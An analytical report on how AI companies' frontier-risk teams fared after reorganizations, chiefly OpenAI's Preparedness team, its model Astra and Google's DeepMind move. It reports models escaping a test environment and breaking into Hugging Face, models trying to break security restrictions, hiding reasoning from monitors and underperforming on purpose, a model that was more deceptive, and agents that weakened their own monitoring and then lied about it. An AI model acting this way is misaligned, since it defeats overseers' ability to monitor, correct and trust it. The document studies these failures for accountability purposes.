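Preparedness's history matters more for frontier risk assessment because this team ran the evaluations for catastrophic risk. Its first head was Aleksander Mądry, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In July 2024, OpenAI reassigned him to AI reasoning work without announcing the change. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over as head, and Tejal Patwardhan began managing the team's daily work.

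Candela held the post for about eight months. In April 2025 he announced on LinkedIn that he had become an intern on an OpenAI healthcare team because he wanted to go back to building things. A spokesperson told Obsolete that he had been closely involved in writing the new version of the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI published the same day. Both heads therefore left for capability or product work. They may have had good personal reasons, but a company that repeatedly moves its head of risk to such work is doing what the multitask model would predict.

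A former senior employee told Obsolete that, for a time, Mądry was the only person in a safety role at OpenAI "who was empowered at all". Another said that information about safety procedures was so scattered that they could never tell what the company had promised or who was working on it. Both complaints are anonymous, and OpenAI's rules have since become more detailed. The second is still worrying, because a company that divides work among several teams needs its staff to know who does what.

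In April 2025, an OpenAI spokesperson said that preparedness work was now spread over several teams, which dealt with capabilities, evaluations and safeguards, and that the company had brought "all governance under the Safety Advisory Group". Sandhini Agarwal, who had worked at OpenAI for five years, had been leading the group for two months. New rules would rotate the group's leadership every year to combine continuity with fresh views.

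Former chairs of the advisory group could take the habit of risk assessment to other parts of OpenAI, as Shell's planners took scenario thinking back to the operating businesses. But a chair who must find another job at OpenAI after a year might hesitate to anger the executives who will offer it. A year is also a short time to learn to judge whether a biology test and a cyber test have both missed something.

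In February 2026 OpenAI appointed Dylan Scandinaro as head of Preparedness, after apparently going about ten months without one. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, the company still had a head of Preparedness in July, hired, in Altman's words, to "prepare for and mitigate" severe risks.

The appointment suggests that OpenAI's leaders were dissatisfied with the 2025 arrangement. Without a head of Preparedness, separate teams could still run their own tests, but nobody was clearly responsible for noticing a danger that no team covered. Alternatively, the arrangement may have worked well enough, but the risks had grown. By spring 2025 OpenAI had found that its best models were close to being able to help a non-expert make a biological weapon, and stronger models followed. Either way, the appointment counts against the idea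 that OpenAI wanted to get rid of the work.

Appointing a new head is easier than rebuilding a team. We can't tell from Scandinaro's new title how many people reported to him or whether he could delay a launch, and OpenAI's rules did not give his post the power to delay one. He may have been able to recover more than most new managers could, because his two predecessors had, at least at first, moved to other jobs within the company instead of leaving. OpenAI most likely lost ten months of looking for new dangers, a task that the April 2025 rules did not assign to anyone by name.

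### Safety goes under research

*OpenAI's Head of Safety Is Leaving the Company* (Zeff, 2026) reported on 10 July 2026 that Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems since 2024, was leaving. OpenAI's safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, who became vice-president of research and safety. Saachi Jain, who had previously led safety teams, became interim head of safety systems under Glaese. Heidecke's job had included the preparedness evaluations, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026). This change therefore directly affected the people who assess models before release, unlike the closure of the three research and advisory teams.

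Mark Chen, the chief research officer, explained the merger in a memo to staff. He wrote that OpenAI was training and releasing models much faster, which made safety work harder to coordinate. He told Zeff that safety staff needed "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. This is the argument for embedding safety staff, and it becomes stronger as the time between releases shrinks.

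The merger might also solve the problem that ruined Superalignment, which was that Leike's team had nobody senior enough to win its share of computing power after Sutskever stopped working. Glaese is responsible for both research and safety, so she can move people and chips to safety without asking another department. But she can also move them to research when a new model is behind schedule. Leike could at least complain that research was taking his team's resources, whereas Jain would have to take that complaint to Glaese, who had made the decision.

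NASA's safety offices had a similar weakness before 2003 because most of their money came from the programmes they reviewed. OpenAI's position was somewhat better because its evaluators did not have to answer to Brockman, who led the product teams and was in charge of selling the model. But they did have to answer to people whose success depended on building stronger models. OpenAI did not explain in July who would decide the evaluators' pay, or whether they could take a finding to the board without going through Glaese and Chen.

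In Zeff's account, Heidecke gave no public reason for leaving. Gizmodo mocked the constant turnover of OpenAI's safety leaders but conceded that it had no direct evidence that the company was cutting safety procedures to release products faster. Executives outside safety also left at around the same time, as the company prepared to sell shares to the public. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* lists the chief revenue officer, a former chief operating officer and Altman's deputy among them. A general change of leadership explains the timing at least as well as a dispute about safety would.

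But the turnover still removed experienced leaders. Agarwal also left in July, so within a few weeks OpenAI lost its head of safety systems, the former leader of Mission Alignment and the first leader of the Safety Advisory Group under the 2025 arrangement. All three had worked there for at least five years. As with the ambulance companies, a staff count would not show how much experience left with them.

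The table sets out who had each task just after the merger, so far as outsiders could tell.

| Task | Earlier owner | Owner in mid-July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Research on controlling AI smarter than people | Superalignment | Partly clear: Glaese headed alignment, but no known team had the four-year goal or a promised share of computing power |
| Research on AI's economic effects | AGI Readiness | Clear: the chief economist took over the team in 2024 |
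| Advice on whether OpenAI is ready for AGI | AGI Readiness | No known owner |
| Work on the company's mission | Mission Alignment | No known owner |
| Evaluations for catastrophic risk | Preparedness | Clear: Scandinaro, with work spread over several teams |
| Leadership of the Safety Advisory Group | Agarwal, from early 2025 | The post existed, but its holder was unclear |
| Management of safety systems | Heidecke | Clear: Jain, as interim head under Glaese |

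Outsiders could name who was responsible for the work OpenAI needed for its next launch, but not for most of the work on more distant or general questions. Economic research was an exception, though it is also useful to a company that has to explain its effect on jobs. This pattern fits the multitask model, but OpenAI had also said publicly in 2024 that it would concentrate on testing models in development. Some of the work with no known owner may have continued in teams that were never publicly named.

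By 18 August, a spokesperson was calling Jain "our head of safety" in a statement to TNW, without the word "interim". It is harder to tell whether the research that Superalignment began has a real successor. Glaese's title shows that someone was in charge of alignment, but Leike had held the same title while executives were turning down his requests for computing power. Outsiders would need to know how much computing power the work gets, and OpenAI has not publicly promised it a share since 2023.

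## Did OpenAI's risk assessment survive the July 2026 change to its Preparedness team?

OpenAI's risk assessments clearly continued after the disputed change to its Preparedness team in late July 2026, but it is much harder to tell whether the people doing them are as free to report bad news as they were before. About five weeks after the change, OpenAI released the first model it had designated Critical. By mid-October it had also shelved a model that failed its safety tests, dismissed three safety researchers and lost one of the people who drafted its safety framework.

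### What is agreed and what is disputed

The *Financial Times* reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July and reassigned its areas of work, including biological and cyber risk, to senior staff in existing teams. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," an OpenAI spokesperson told TNW on 18 August, adding that the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The *Financial Times* had not withdrawn its report by then.

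The two accounts agree on most of the facts: each subject has a senior lead, the work continues, and nobody seems to have lost a job. They disagree on whether the people involved are still a team. That is partly a question of what "team" means, because a shared name doesn't determine how closely specialists work together.

OpenAI seems to have split the Preparedness team's tasks under a single manager, and probably no one there still has the whole of catastrophic risk as a main job. Dylan Scandinaro, the head of Preparedness, had that job until July. He stayed at OpenAI, but according to TNW he now works on the implications of AI that improves itself, which is only part of his old subject. In its denial, OpenAI did not mention a new head of Preparedness. Jain has authority over all three subjects and is accountable for the combined picture, but she also manages the rest of the company's safety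 systems.

### The case for integration and the case against

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, defended the change. Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* quotes him as saying that the company's progress called for "more robust" safeguards and that the restructuring would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development". His statement also makes it hard to believe that the change was minor.

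OpenAI's work that summer gives his argument some support. After the July incident, engineers had to check the company's research workloads one by one to decide which could safely resume. A central risk team could have demanded these checks, but only people who knew the systems could do them. TNW adds that colleagues can send warnings to a central team and then forget about them.

Critics mainly object that no single team now sees everything. They also distrust the timing, since OpenAI made the change within weeks of discovering that it could not contain its own models. The company described the change as streamlining before selling shares to the public, and Sam Altman had been telling staff to drop "side quests" and concentrate on ChatGPT. Cost and focus were therefore among the reasons, whatever the merits of integration.

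Some of the criticism deserves less weight. Jan Leike told the *Financial Times* that OpenAI was neglecting safety in favour of products, but he had left two years earlier, so he could not have seen the July change from inside. An anonymous source told the newspaper that staff worried the company was "not focused enough on the ball". The remark could refer to safety, to competition with Anthropic or to the many reshuffles.

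### From the July incident to Astra's release

In July, OpenAI disclosed that the models that broke into Hugging Face's systems had escaped from a test environment. The company immediately stopped running its most capable models in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools that reach the internet. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful attempts, on the latest models it meant to release.

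The August warning that Astra might be Critical is better evidence of foresight than those emergency measures, because Astra had no part in the incident. OpenAI ran evaluations over a few days, consulted experts, reached its conclusion on the night of 6 August and published it the next day. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. OpenAI could instead have kept training while it waited for firmer results.

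On 18 August, OpenAI wrote that the slowdown still had a significant number of Astra workloads on hold, along with its largest planned reinforcement learning run. The company had also begun to monitor every use of Astra that involved tools, and it estimated that this monitoring took about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

On 28 August OpenAI restarted a large training run after putting new security requirements in place, but it kept some smaller experiments on hold. It designated Astra as Critical on 1 September and released it on 3 September, 27 days after the first public warning.

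### What the tests of Astra found

Some of the tests measured how dangerous Astra was. OpenAI concluded that the model had reached the Critical level based on its perfect score on known software flaws, its success on the newer set of 20, and its attacks on a hardened browser and operating system. A model meets the threshold if it can either develop working attacks on previously unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. To avoid the Critical rating, OpenAI could have argued that one browser and one operating system are not "many" systems. It did not, which suggests that its assessors could still reach an unwelcome finding.

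Other tests measured the safeguards, mostly by comparing Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI published the first two results in the table on 1 September and the others at launch.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited cyber requests refused, when testers tried to trick the model | 59% | 91.5% |
| Attempts to break into surrounding security systems instead of doing a very hard assigned task | 56% of tests | None |
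| Flags for more serious misaligned behaviour, in a simulation of over 54,000 internal coding tasks | Baseline | About half as many |
| Control over what it reveals in its written reasoning | Lower | Higher |

The share of requests that succeeded fell from 41% to 8.5%, which is a large improvement, but attackers can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made ten would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once, compared with more than 99% for Sol. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has other protections, including monitoring for suspicious accounts, so repeated attempts also make an attacker easier to catch. Still, a refusal rate alone cannot establish that a model is safe to release.

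The absence of break-in attempts is encouraging too, but how encouraging depends on how many tests OpenAI ran. A model with a 3% chance of attempting a break-in on each test would still have about a 5% chance of making no attempts in 100 tests. OpenAI had based this test on the Hugging Face incident and had trained Astra to respect security restrictions. The result is therefore good evidence that OpenAI had dealt with a failure it knew about, but weaker evidence about failures it had not yet seen.

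The last row affects how far the other rows can be trusted. Astra was better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include anything incriminating there. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was hiding coded messages in ordinary text, and its other tests suggested that Astra was less inclined to break rules. But some of the evidence that Astra was less inclined to break rules comes from monitors. The number of flags could have halved because Astra misbehaved less, because the monitors detected less, or both.

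OpenAI released the model anyway and told the public about the problem. A more cautious company might have waited until it could see the model's reasoning more clearly. The choice depends on how far good behaviour in tests can make up for reduced visibility into that reasoning, which OpenAI's framework does not settle.

### Did OpenAI follow its rule on halting development?

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has had separate thresholds for release and for further training since 2023, and thezvi praised this at the time in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*. The current version requires sufficient safeguards during the development of a Critical model, and OpenAI must halt development until it has specified them.

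Read literally, this rule applied to Astra only from 1 September, when OpenAI decided that the model was Critical. By then the company had written its new requirements, so the rule no longer required a halt. Under this reading, a company could keep training a dangerous model for as long as it delayed that decision. To its credit, OpenAI did not rely on this reading, and began to restrict work on Astra as soon as it thought the model might be Critical.

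But from 7 August OpenAI paused only the activities that did not meet its stricter security controls. On a strict reading, "halt further development" meant stopping all training of Astra until the company had finished writing its standards. OpenAI could answer that it had listed the necessary controls on 7 August, so only work without those controls had to stop. That reading is reasonable but generous to OpenAI, because the list described measures it was still putting in place, and on 18 August it wrote that it was still building up its evidence of alignment before going ahead with its largest run.

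OpenAI had held back its larger runs to protect the training of future versions of Astra. It resumed a large run on 28 August, four days before it announced that the existing version was Critical. The rule allows this if the new safeguards were sufficient, but outsiders had to take the company's word that they were.

On 1 September, OpenAI published its standard for a Critical cyber model. Safeguards had to "robustly prevent" malicious users from developing attacks on hardened systems, and had to "rapidly detect and contain" harmful actions by the model itself. In the same announcement, OpenAI declared Astra's safeguards sufficient for release. The standard sets no numerical threshold for either requirement. Astra refused 91.5% of the trick requests, but without a threshold, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether 80% would have been a failure.

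OpenAI also did not revise the rule to let Astra through. On 18 August, it wrote that it needed an approach that went beyond its current framework. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) took this to mean that the company was rewriting the whole rulebook, but OpenAI itself promised to "evolve" the framework. The company therefore assessed its first Critical model under rules it already considered too narrow.

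The public evidence indicates that OpenAI followed its own lenient interpretation of the rule. The dispute over the Preparedness team matters most here, because whether OpenAI complied depended on what "halt" covers, and OpenAI has not said who decided that.

### The model that OpenAI shelved

OpenAI planned to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the company had shelved the model in late September. Jain said it had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, it was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within its authorized tasks. Constantin (2026) also reported, in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, that OpenAI cancelled the launch because the model had failed the company's own safety tests.

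OpenAI's decision to give up a planned launch is the best single piece of evidence that risk assessment still had an effect. No accident forced the decision, and OpenAI made it while preparing to sell shares. Jain, the head of safety, explained the decision, and so evidently had some influence over it.

The decision probably cost OpenAI less than holding back the original Astra would have, because customers could keep using the model released on 3 September. It was also based on tests of alignment (whether the model behaves as people intend) rather than the tests of dangerous capability that made up most of Preparedness's work. An alignment group could therefore have produced the same result even if the old team's work had not survived the change.

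The failure of GPT-6.1 is also a reason to be cautious about the results OpenAI published for its predecessor, Astra. Astra was OpenAI's best-aligned model in early September, but GPT-6.1 failed before the end of the month. Small changes in training can apparently undo a good result, so assessors have to test every version thoroughly. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November, as Zvi noted in *AI #195* (2026). OpenAI's release gate may have worked, with the company rejecting one model and fixing the next, or OpenAI may have kept submitting models until one happened to pass. To know which, we would need to know what OpenAI changed between the two versions and whether it wrote new tests for the second.

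### Three dismissals

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, at almost the same time as it shelved GPT-6.1. On 8 October the researchers published a letter they had sent to the company's safety oversight groups. OpenAI replied the next day that an investigation had found the researchers broke "clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

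The researchers give a different account in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak wrote that OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, which the company itself had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working on OpenAI's commitments to keep its AI monitorable, and the letter says he removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He believes the company fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

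Both accounts could be partly true. An employee can break a confidentiality rule while telling an outside investigator something the investigator needs to know. Judging the case requires knowing what the three shared, whether anyone had approved it, and whether OpenAI had punished others for similar conduct, but OpenAI has not given those details. Joshua Achiam, its former chief futurist, accepted that safety researchers should not be free to disclose every technical secret. But he argued that the kind of information involved was crucial to whether such a drastic step was justified, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026).

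The letter warned that the way OpenAI had communicated the dismissals was discouraging open disagreement about safety. This could happen even if all three dismissals were justified. Suppose an evaluator finds a weakness in a safeguard and is deciding how much to tell an outside tester. If three colleagues have just lost their jobs over something similar, and the evaluator doesn't know exactly what they did wrong, it is safer for the evaluator to say less. OpenAI could reduce the damage by stating what information staff may share and with whom.

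OpenAI also has a legitimate interest in being able to trust employees with secrets. If it cannot, it will share fewer of them with its own safety staff and outside testers, and both will do worse work. The dismissals show that OpenAI was willing to lose much of its safety researchers' trust, but they do not show that it was suppressing a finding about a model.

### David Robinson's resignation

David Robinson, who had led the safety team's work on transparency, explained in *The Atlantic* on 3 October why he had resigned. He had spent three and a half years at OpenAI, helped draft the Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier launches, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026).

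Robinson criticized what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which means releasing a system and strengthening its safeguards as problems appear. He thought this had become too dangerous because the failures it allows grow with the models' abilities. He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear plants, with slow planning and several layers of backup, so that one mistake could not cause a disaster. 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, a dramatic Chinese retelling of the essay, adds that he could not recall a colleague with practical experience keeping aircraft, reactors or the financial system safe.

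Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) quotes him calling his former colleagues smart and hard-working people who try to make good choices. But he complained that they moved from one launch to the next too quickly to take the care he thought necessary.

OpenAI replied that it pauses training and holds back models when it needs to slow down. It had done both in the preceding three months. But those events also fit Robinson's description, because OpenAI tightened the security of its research systems after models escaped from them, and it extended its monitoring to all training with tools only after learning that partial monitoring was not enough.

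Some readers doubted his motives. 凤凰网 quotes online comments saying that people who leave AI companies for reasons of conscience should disclose how many shares they own and have sold. The request is fair, though a former employee who still owned shares could lose money by criticizing the company just before it went public.

The essay is weaker evidence about the effect of the July change than it first appears, because Robinson spent nearly all of his time at OpenAI before it and his complaints concern the company's speed and culture. If he is right, the assessments were already less careful than they should have been when Preparedness was still a named team with its own head, so their survival would be less reassuring.

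His departure may still do some harm of its own, because OpenAI was planning a new version of its framework and had just lost someone who knew the reasoning behind the current one. But 华尔街见闻 notes that he was advertising for an editor of safety reports as late as 10 September, so the company was still hiring for this kind of work.

### Failures of monitoring

The leads for biology, cybersecurity and self-improvement can each run the tests for their own subject. A model that interferes with the company's monitoring is harder to assign to one lead. The interference may require cyber skills, may happen while the model is doing AI research, and could spoil the evidence all three leads depend on. OpenAI's framework warns of this combination.

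OpenAI has already seen minor versions of it. In October the company disclosed two cases in which its AI agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring, and one agent then falsely denied doing so. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reported that the company thought the behavior might be harmless persistence but had no satisfying explanation.

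Robinson described another failure in his essay, according to 华尔街见闻. After OpenAI strengthened its defences following the Hugging Face incident, a monitoring system raised an alarm during training but did not stop the model. Someone stopped the run manually two and a half hours later. Under the procedure OpenAI published on 18 August, staff should pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false. If that procedure applied to this alarm, staff took five times as long as it allows.

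These failures show that the danger crossing all three subjects is real, and that OpenAI needs someone with enough time to study it. Jain is well placed to see it because all three leads report to her. Someone at OpenAI also has to consider at least part of it, because the company's governance framework applies in some cases to models used only internally, where the risk comes from circumventing oversight. The failures do not prove that the July change did damage, however. AI agents can misread instructions however a company is organized, and Preparedness had not prevented trouble either, since TNW reports that the models in the July incident had been active for months before anyone caught them. OpenAI also disclosed the two October cases itself.

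### Why the comparison before and after July is weak

OpenAI was still using the old team's tests when outsiders could first look for damage from the reorganization. It reached its August conclusion about Astra roughly a week after the reported break-up. A full set of cyber evaluations takes longer than that to design, so the credit for that warning probably belongs largely to people who worked under the old arrangement. Work done under the new arrangement deserves more of the credit for what followed, including the rebuilt test of 20 flaws.

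OpenAI was also under unusual pressure. Democrats in the House of Representatives had written to demand answers about rogue agents, a British regulator was watching, METR was investigating the July incident, and investors were about to examine the company. Any management would have been careful in those weeks. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who has warned publicly about losing control of AI, also joined the board's Safety and Security Committee on 9 September, 华尔街见闻 reported. Better oversight by the board could hide a loss of capacity lower in the company.

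Within a few weeks in July, OpenAI lost its head of safety systems, put safety under research, discovered the Hugging Face break-in, rebuilt its research security and reorganized Preparedness. If its risk assessments improve or decline next year, any of these could be the cause, and their effects can't be separated.

The August warning is only weak evidence that the assessment process was still healthy, as some invented numbers illustrate. Suppose a healthy process would have produced the warning 90% of the time, and a damaged one 70% of the time, because it still had the old tests and a worried public. Someone who first thought the two equally likely should then be 56% confident that the process was healthy. If a healthy process was also twice as likely to stop GPT-6.1 Astra, that confidence should rise to 72%. The October dismissals should lower it again, by an amount that depends on whose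 account is true.

TNW proposed watching whether OpenAI announces its next pause or somebody else discovers it. The GPT-6.1 case was unclear by that test, because the news came through the *Wall Street Journal* but Jain explained the decision openly. A new evaluation for a danger that nobody at OpenAI had listed before July would be more informative, because the company could not have inherited that evaluation from the old team.

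### The five tests

So far, the evidence that OpenAI's risk assessment survived is strongest on the effect test, which counts against decoupling. Survival on the coverage test is more doubtful, as the multitask model predicts. The table gives a judgement on each test as of early December 2026.

| Test | Evidence that it survived | Evidence that it did not | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuity | Full evaluations and a system card for Astra | No known new head of Preparedness | Survived for launches |
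| Competence | Testers replaced a suspect benchmark and found serious new abilities | Astra could hide deliberate underperformance; much of the method was inherited | Good so far, but too early to judge |
| Coverage | Senior leads for all three tracked subjects, under one manager | Monitoring failures cut across subjects; no known dedicated owner for unlisted dangers | Doubtful |
| Independence | The Critical designation and the disclosure that Astra was harder to monitor | Dismissals after contact with an outside evaluator; safety still sits under research | Present in August and September, less certain since October |
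| Effect | Paused work on Astra and a cancelled launch | OpenAI interpreted its halting rule leniently | Survived, under heavy outside pressure |

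## What happened at Google, Microsoft, Meta and other companies?

OpenAI broke up teams that worked on severe risks from its most capable models. Most of the teams that other technology companies have cut or moved worked on other problems, such as biased algorithms, privacy or products that could hurt their users. The main exception is Google's AI Responsibility team, which tests the Gemini models for weapons risks. Users lose a valuable protection when a company stops checking whether its photo software treats women fairly, but that change is little evidence of whether the company's next model could help someone make a virus.

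| Team or staff | Main subject | What changed | Severe risks from frontier models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, AI Responsibility | Weapons risks and chatbots' effects on users | Move planned for September 2026 | Yes, in part |
| Google, Responsible Innovation | Whether products followed company principles | Split in early 2024 | Mostly no |
| Microsoft, Ethics and Society | Advice to product designers | Cut in 2022, ended in 2023 | No |
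| Meta, Responsible AI | Fairness and product harm | Dissolved in 2023 | No |
| Meta, product risk reviewers | Privacy, young users, harmful content | Partly automated and cut in 2025 | Mostly no |
| Twitter, machine-learning ethics | Bias in its algorithms | Dissolved in 2022 | No |
| xAI, safety staff | Misuse and model behaviour | Several senior people left by January 2026 | In part |
| Anthropic, several teams | Severe risks and safeguards | Rules changed in February 2026, teams stayed | Yes |

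### Google moves its weapons testers to global affairs

In August 2026 Demis Hassabis stepped aside as chief executive of Google DeepMind, the London-based lab that builds Gemini, and became its chairman. Koray Kavukcuoglu took charge while remaining Google's chief AI architect, according to Google's *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. Three DeepMind engineers told Fortune (2026) that power was shifting to Google's California headquarters and that the lab was losing some independence.

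Later that month the *Wall Street Journal* reported that, according to an internal email, Google was moving the roughly 90 people on its AI Responsibility team from DeepMind to global affairs, the division that handles lobbying and public policy. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) dated the move to early September and described it as part of a wider reorganization.

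The team tests Google's models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, which is frontier risk assessment. It also studies how people use chatbots and how chatbots affect them psychologically. Much of that research concerns ordinary product harm, but it overlaps with frontier risk assessment because Google's safety framework also covers harmful manipulation.

According to Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind's 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026), which summarizes the *Journal*'s report, staff told their managers that the move would weaken their independence and make it harder to see what the Gemini teams were building. Some asked to transfer to research groups that were staying in DeepMind, but Google refused. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* adds the worry that the team would become worse at detecting threats.

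Google replied that bringing its responsibility teams together would give them more influence over the safety of its models and products. *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (Darth Sahara, 2026) reports more specific promises from Helen King, the vice-president who leads the team. She said that the team's work would not change, that it would keep its staff numbers, computing power and access to DeepMind, and that Google would still support publishing its research.

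Other safety teams, which work on model behaviour, privacy and security, were to stay in DeepMind, according to Daily News' *Google Moves AI Responsibility Team Out of DeepMind, Raising Safety Independence Concerns*, a short unsigned summary that deserves some caution. If it is right, Google has separated the people who test for weapons risks from those who study whether a model misbehaves of its own accord.

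### Would the move make the testers more independent or less?

The team should gain independence by one standard. Global affairs does not build Gemini or set its launch dates, so the testers' new managers have less reason to hurry them. NASA's safety offices lacked this kind of independence before 2003 because the programmes they reviewed also funded them.

But a department that deals with governments has its own reasons to dislike bad news. Suppose the testers find that a new model gives real help with nerve agents. Inside DeepMind, this would most annoy the people waiting to release the model. In global affairs, it might annoy colleagues who had just told a legislature that the company's voluntary testing was working. A manager there may not want to block the finding, but may want to reword it before anyone outside reads it. The move could ease pressure on the tests but increase pressure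 on what Google publishes about them.

The testers who moved to global affairs in 2026 joined a division that had some experience of safety work as well as lobbying, which helps Google's case. Global affairs already contained trust and safety, the group that fights abuse of Google's services, when Google broke up an earlier team in 2024. *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog* describes how the company divided Responsible Innovation, a team of about 30 that reviewed projects against Google's AI principles. A spokesperson said that 10% of the staff, about three people, would stay where they were and that the rest had moved to trust and safety. Nobody seems to have lost a job, and a council at DeepMind handled reviews of the most advanced models.

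Google's history makes its explanation harder to accept. In April 2024 it moved its research division's Responsible AI teams into DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled", as it wrote in *Building for our AI future*. It moved other responsibility teams to trust and safety at around the same time. Two years later it decided to move testers away from where it builds the models. Both decisions could be right, since different teams need to work closely with different colleagues, but testing a model for weapons risks depends heavily on early access to it. In its statement about uniting its responsibility teams, Google does not address what testers lose by moving away from the people who build the models.

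One advantage of refusing the transfer requests was that it kept together a group who knew how to do the tests. But the refusal may weaken the testing if the people who wanted to stay in DeepMind now leave the company and take most of their experience with them, as the departing paramedics in Mississippi did.

### What the Gemini 4 reports can show

Google announced Argon, the first Gemini 4 model, on 30 September, about four weeks after the planned move. It gave the model to cybersecurity defenders first (Riley, 2026, *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders*). Everyone else got access on 13 October.

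Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) shows that the company continued testing for weapons risks. Its roughly 12 pages on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks cover threat models, assessments against Google's capability thresholds, further tests with fixed questions, and testing by outsiders. One part examines whether the model noticed that it was being tested or deliberately underperformed, a demanding question that a team treating the report as a formality could have skipped.

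The range of subjects had also grown. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), from the November before the move, covered weapons risks, cybersecurity, harmful manipulation and the use of AI to speed up AI research. Its approach to misalignment was only exploratory. The Argon report has at least 30 pages on loss of control, including a separate assessment of the model's alignment. Google concluded that Argon was automating some parts of AI research but not significantly speeding up the process as a whole.

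The move probably didn't cause this growth. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, dates the current version of the framework to 17 April 2026, months before the announcement about the team. In that version, Google DeepMind (2025) added "tracked" capability levels in some subjects to the critical levels it already used. The Argon report applies both kinds of level to weapons risks and to loss of control. Only four weeks separated the planned move from the announcement, so the testers must have designed much of this work while they were still part of DeepMind.

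It is harder to tell whether the weapons testers were still free to report bad news. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presented Google's approach to the model's safety and security on the day it became generally available. But Anca Dragan became DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment in 2024, and model behaviour is one of the subjects that reportedly stayed in the laboratory. A statement from that side of the company is weak evidence about whether the testers, who were due to answer to global affairs, were independent.

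The two-week head start for cybersecurity defenders raises a similar problem. It suggests that an assessment of Argon's abilities changed how Google released the model, which would pass the effect test. But security staff were also due to remain in DeepMind, and early access for defenders is good publicity as well as good safety practice.

The arrangement came under more strain with later models. *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) introduced Google's strongest model on 28 October, with particular strengths in cybersecurity and long tasks, and Google made it generally available 13 days later. *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) followed on 18 November, three weeks after the Carbon announcement. A tester who hears about a new model a week late loses a third of that time. A tester in another division depends on somebody remembering to send a message, whereas colleagues in the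 same laboratory might have mentioned the model over lunch.

Outsiders can easily check King's promises in a year by asking whether the team still has about 90 people, how many papers it has published, and how long before each launch it first got to use the model. They could also ask who looks for new dangers. Google DeepMind's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023) listed foresight research among the company's responsibility work, and it is unclear who does that research after the move.

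A lapse at Google would not by itself show that the move was a mistake. In 2025, the company published its safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks late (Kahn and Nolan, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*), and the responsibility team was inside DeepMind at the time.

### Microsoft closes the team between the rules and the products

Microsoft's Ethics and Society team worked on harm from the company's products. It helped designers apply Microsoft's AI principles to particular products, and some members studied the risks of adding OpenAI's models to Microsoft software. The team was largest in 2020, when it had about 30 people, including engineers, designers and philosophers.

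In October 2022 Microsoft cut the team to about seven people and moved most of the others elsewhere in the company. *Platformer* later obtained a recording of the meeting where John Montgomery, a corporate vice-president for AI, explained the decision. He said top executives were pressing hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers "at a very high speed". He declined an employee's request to reconsider, but said the team was not going away and more of its work would happen inside product teams. In March 2023 he told the remaining seven Microsoft was ending the team.

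Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which writes the company's rules and reviews sensitive uses of the technology. A former member of the Ethics and Society team told *Platformer* that people would read the office's principles and not know how to apply them, and that the team's job was to show them how. After March 2023, product teams had to work that out themselves or ask the specialists who had joined them.

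Natasha Crampton, who heads the office, defended the change in May 2023. She wrote that Microsoft had moved former Ethics and Society staff into its research and design teams to spread their expertise, and had then made a hard decision to close the rest of the team. She added that nearly 350 people at Microsoft worked on responsible AI, 129 of them full time. Within a year the total had passed 400, so Microsoft can fairly say that it was expanding the work when it closed the team.

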